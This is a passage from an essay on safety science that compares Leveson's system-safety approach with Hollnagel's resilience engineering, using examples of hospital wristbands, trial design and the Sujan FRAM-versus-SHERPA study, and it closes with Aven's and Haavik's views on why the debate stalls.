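| Serious harm to patients | 10 in 10,000 patients | 7 in 10,000 | about 148,000 patients |
| Jet accidents | 1.6 in a million flights | 0.8 in a million | about 29 million flights |

The aviation trial would need more than two years of all the world's jet departures, at the rate in Holbrook's figures, and could detect an effect only if the method halved accidents. The hospital trial would be feasible for a national health service. It would need more patients than the table shows, because patients on the same ward share nurses and printers, so their outcomes aren't independent.

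A trial that counted errors would be much cheaper than one that counted accidents, and would be a reasonable first step. The researchers would have to choose errors that plausibly lead to harm, such as giving a patient someone else's drug. Neither school can fairly blame a lack of such trials on the rarity of accidents.

### Predictions that could turn out to be wrong

Rae and colleagues think the shortage of trials is part of a deeper problem. They borrow a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged a research programme by whether its theories kept making new predictions and whether some of these came true. Newton's physics passed this test for a long time because it led astronomers to look for planets that they then found. But it could not explain a change in Mercury's orbit that general relativity could.

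Rae and colleagues argue that, by this standard, safety science is stagnating. Companies adopt an attractive theory before anyone has tested it, and researchers then publish applications of it instead of checking its predictions. Rae and colleagues say that STAMP is almost the same theory as it was in 2004, despite many case studies. They also know of no case where STAMP and FRAM make different, testable predictions, so researchers cannot use evidence to choose between them.

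Requiring new predictions may be a little harsh on STAMP and FRAM, because engineers use them mainly to decide where to look for problems. A checklist makes no new predictions either, but researchers can still test whether people who use it make fewer mistakes. The two schools' advice does lead to different predictions if it is specific enough.

A health service could randomly divide wards like the one with the unreliable wristbands into four groups. One group would get better wristbands and a quick second way to identify patients, another an extra nurse on each shift, a third both, and the last neither. A system-safety engineer should expect the redesign to prevent more wrong-patient errors than the extra nurse would. A resilience engineer should expect the wards with an extra nurse to give fewer late doses when something happens that the redesign did not cover, such as a network failure.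 The results could contradict either prediction. They would also show whether each measure works better when combined with the other, which aviation statistics can't show.

Rae and colleagues would probably approve of the trial but want researchers to watch the nurses first. They propose studying work rather than accidents, because investigators have already filtered the information about an accident and because the details of an accident can fit too many theories. Hollnagel recommends something similar. Leveson could reply that researchers who study only work still have to show which parts of it affect the number of accidents.

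### Proposals to use both

A comment under Hochstein's 2020 post on Surfing Complexity, apparently by a reader, offers a way to reconcile the two approaches. It says that depending on people to adapt is "both dangerous and inevitable", so organisations should design systems to reduce the danger, build up people's expertise by studying how they really work, and expect each effort to help the other.

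Operator adaptation can be both dangerous and unavoidable, so the two claims don't contradict each other. If both are true, even a very good design won't remove the need for adaptation, but designers should still try to reduce that need. A hospital that can afford new wristbands or another nurse, but not both, still has to choose between them. And "unavoidable" is too strong for some hazards, since nobody has to adapt to prevent a wrong connection between tubes that don't fit together.

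Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, proposes using ideas from risk science to decide which approach suits a situation. He argues that risk gets too little attention in the literature on Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety-III. In earlier work, Aven and Renn defined risk by how uncertain an activity's consequences are and how severely they could affect something people value. A hospital could use this definition to compare its problems. Connecting the wrong tubes can be deadly, but how it happens is well understood, which favours a designed control. If an outpatient unit starts performing an unfamiliar operation, nobody may know what is likely to go wrong, which is a reason to have extra experienced staff available.

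This is more helpful than saying that both approaches matter, because it gives a reason to treat the two problems differently. But somebody has to judge how uncertain the consequences are, so Leveson and Hollnagel could both accept Aven's definition and still disagree about the outpatient unit.

Sujan and colleagues studied a 54-bed surgical emergency unit in an English hospital, where staff have to notice when a patient is getting worse after an operation and call for help in time. One researcher analysed this work with both FRAM and SHERPA, a conventional method for predicting human error.

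In SHERPA, an analyst divides a job into steps and works out how a person could get each one wrong, what would follow and what makes the error more likely. The researcher, with help from three clinicians from the unit and one from outside, found a credible failure for every step. For example, a busy nurse might measure a patient's vital signs late, which would delay the call for help. Most of the suggested improvements were familiar, including adequate staffing, better procedures and training.

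For the FRAM analysis, the researchers held 31 interviews as well as workshops, and learned why the timing varied. Nurses sometimes put off measurements to let a patient sleep or to attend to someone who seemed sicker. Doctors who had a bad feeling about a patient asked for more frequent measurements and wanted to hear about smaller changes. The researchers also found a danger in simply demanding more alerts, because colleagues may respond less urgently if nurses often call them unnecessarily. The suggestions were broader: shared workspaces where staff can mention worries, and plans made on admission for how a patient might deteriorate.

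Sujan and colleagues conclude that both methods are useful. It is easy to explain how a SHERPA recommendation would reduce a particular risk, but such recommendations may change little. FRAM recommendations address more of the system, but the team that makes them may lack the authority to carry them out.

The study demonstrates well how the methods can complement each other, but it can't show which would save more patients, because the researchers did not measure outcomes or set out to evaluate the methods independently. They also consulted far more people for FRAM, which could partly explain why it gave a more detailed account.

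Leveson would also object that the conventional half of the comparison left out a step she considers essential. Analysts using SHERPA are supposed to consider removing a hazard before they turn to training and procedures, but the researchers did not insist on this order because other researchers have questioned whether it suits healthcare. SHERPA also examines people's tasks one by one instead of analysing a control structure, as STPA does. The results suggest that FRAM adds something to SHERPA, but they do not show what it would add to a good STPA.

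### Why the argument continues

In *Debates and politics in safety science*, Haavik (2021) suggests why such arguments stall. He examined three debates, including the one over Safety-I and Safety-II, and concluded that the participants had settled into an "unspoken truce". He thinks they differ about complexity, events and uncertainty without saying so. His explanation fits the dispute between Leveson and Hollnagel quite well, although he did not discuss Leveson's reply to Hollnagel and wrote that Safety-II lacked willing opponents.

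Complexity can mean that the parts of a system interact in unexpected ways, or that people can't describe the system well enough to manage it. Leveson is mostly concerned with the first problem and Hollnagel with the second, so both could be right about the same hospital. Leveson also looks for hazards, while Hollnagel looks for successes.

Haavik illustrates uncertainty with road deaths, which campaigners can blame on a drunk driver, an unsafe car, or planners who allow bars that people can reach only by car. Each explanation makes someone different responsible for the remedy. Safety researchers make a similar choice when they describe a spare barcode as evidence of a design fault or of a nurse's skill, and their choice may affect whether the hospital pays for wristbands or for staff.

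Haavik recommends making these differences explicit and drawing on sociologists' methods for studying work, which could stop the two schools from talking past each other. Rae and colleagues explain the stalemate more simply, saying that theorists argue while the researchers who could test their claims each work within a single theory. Clearer definitions would make a trial easier to design, but researchers would still need to carry it out.
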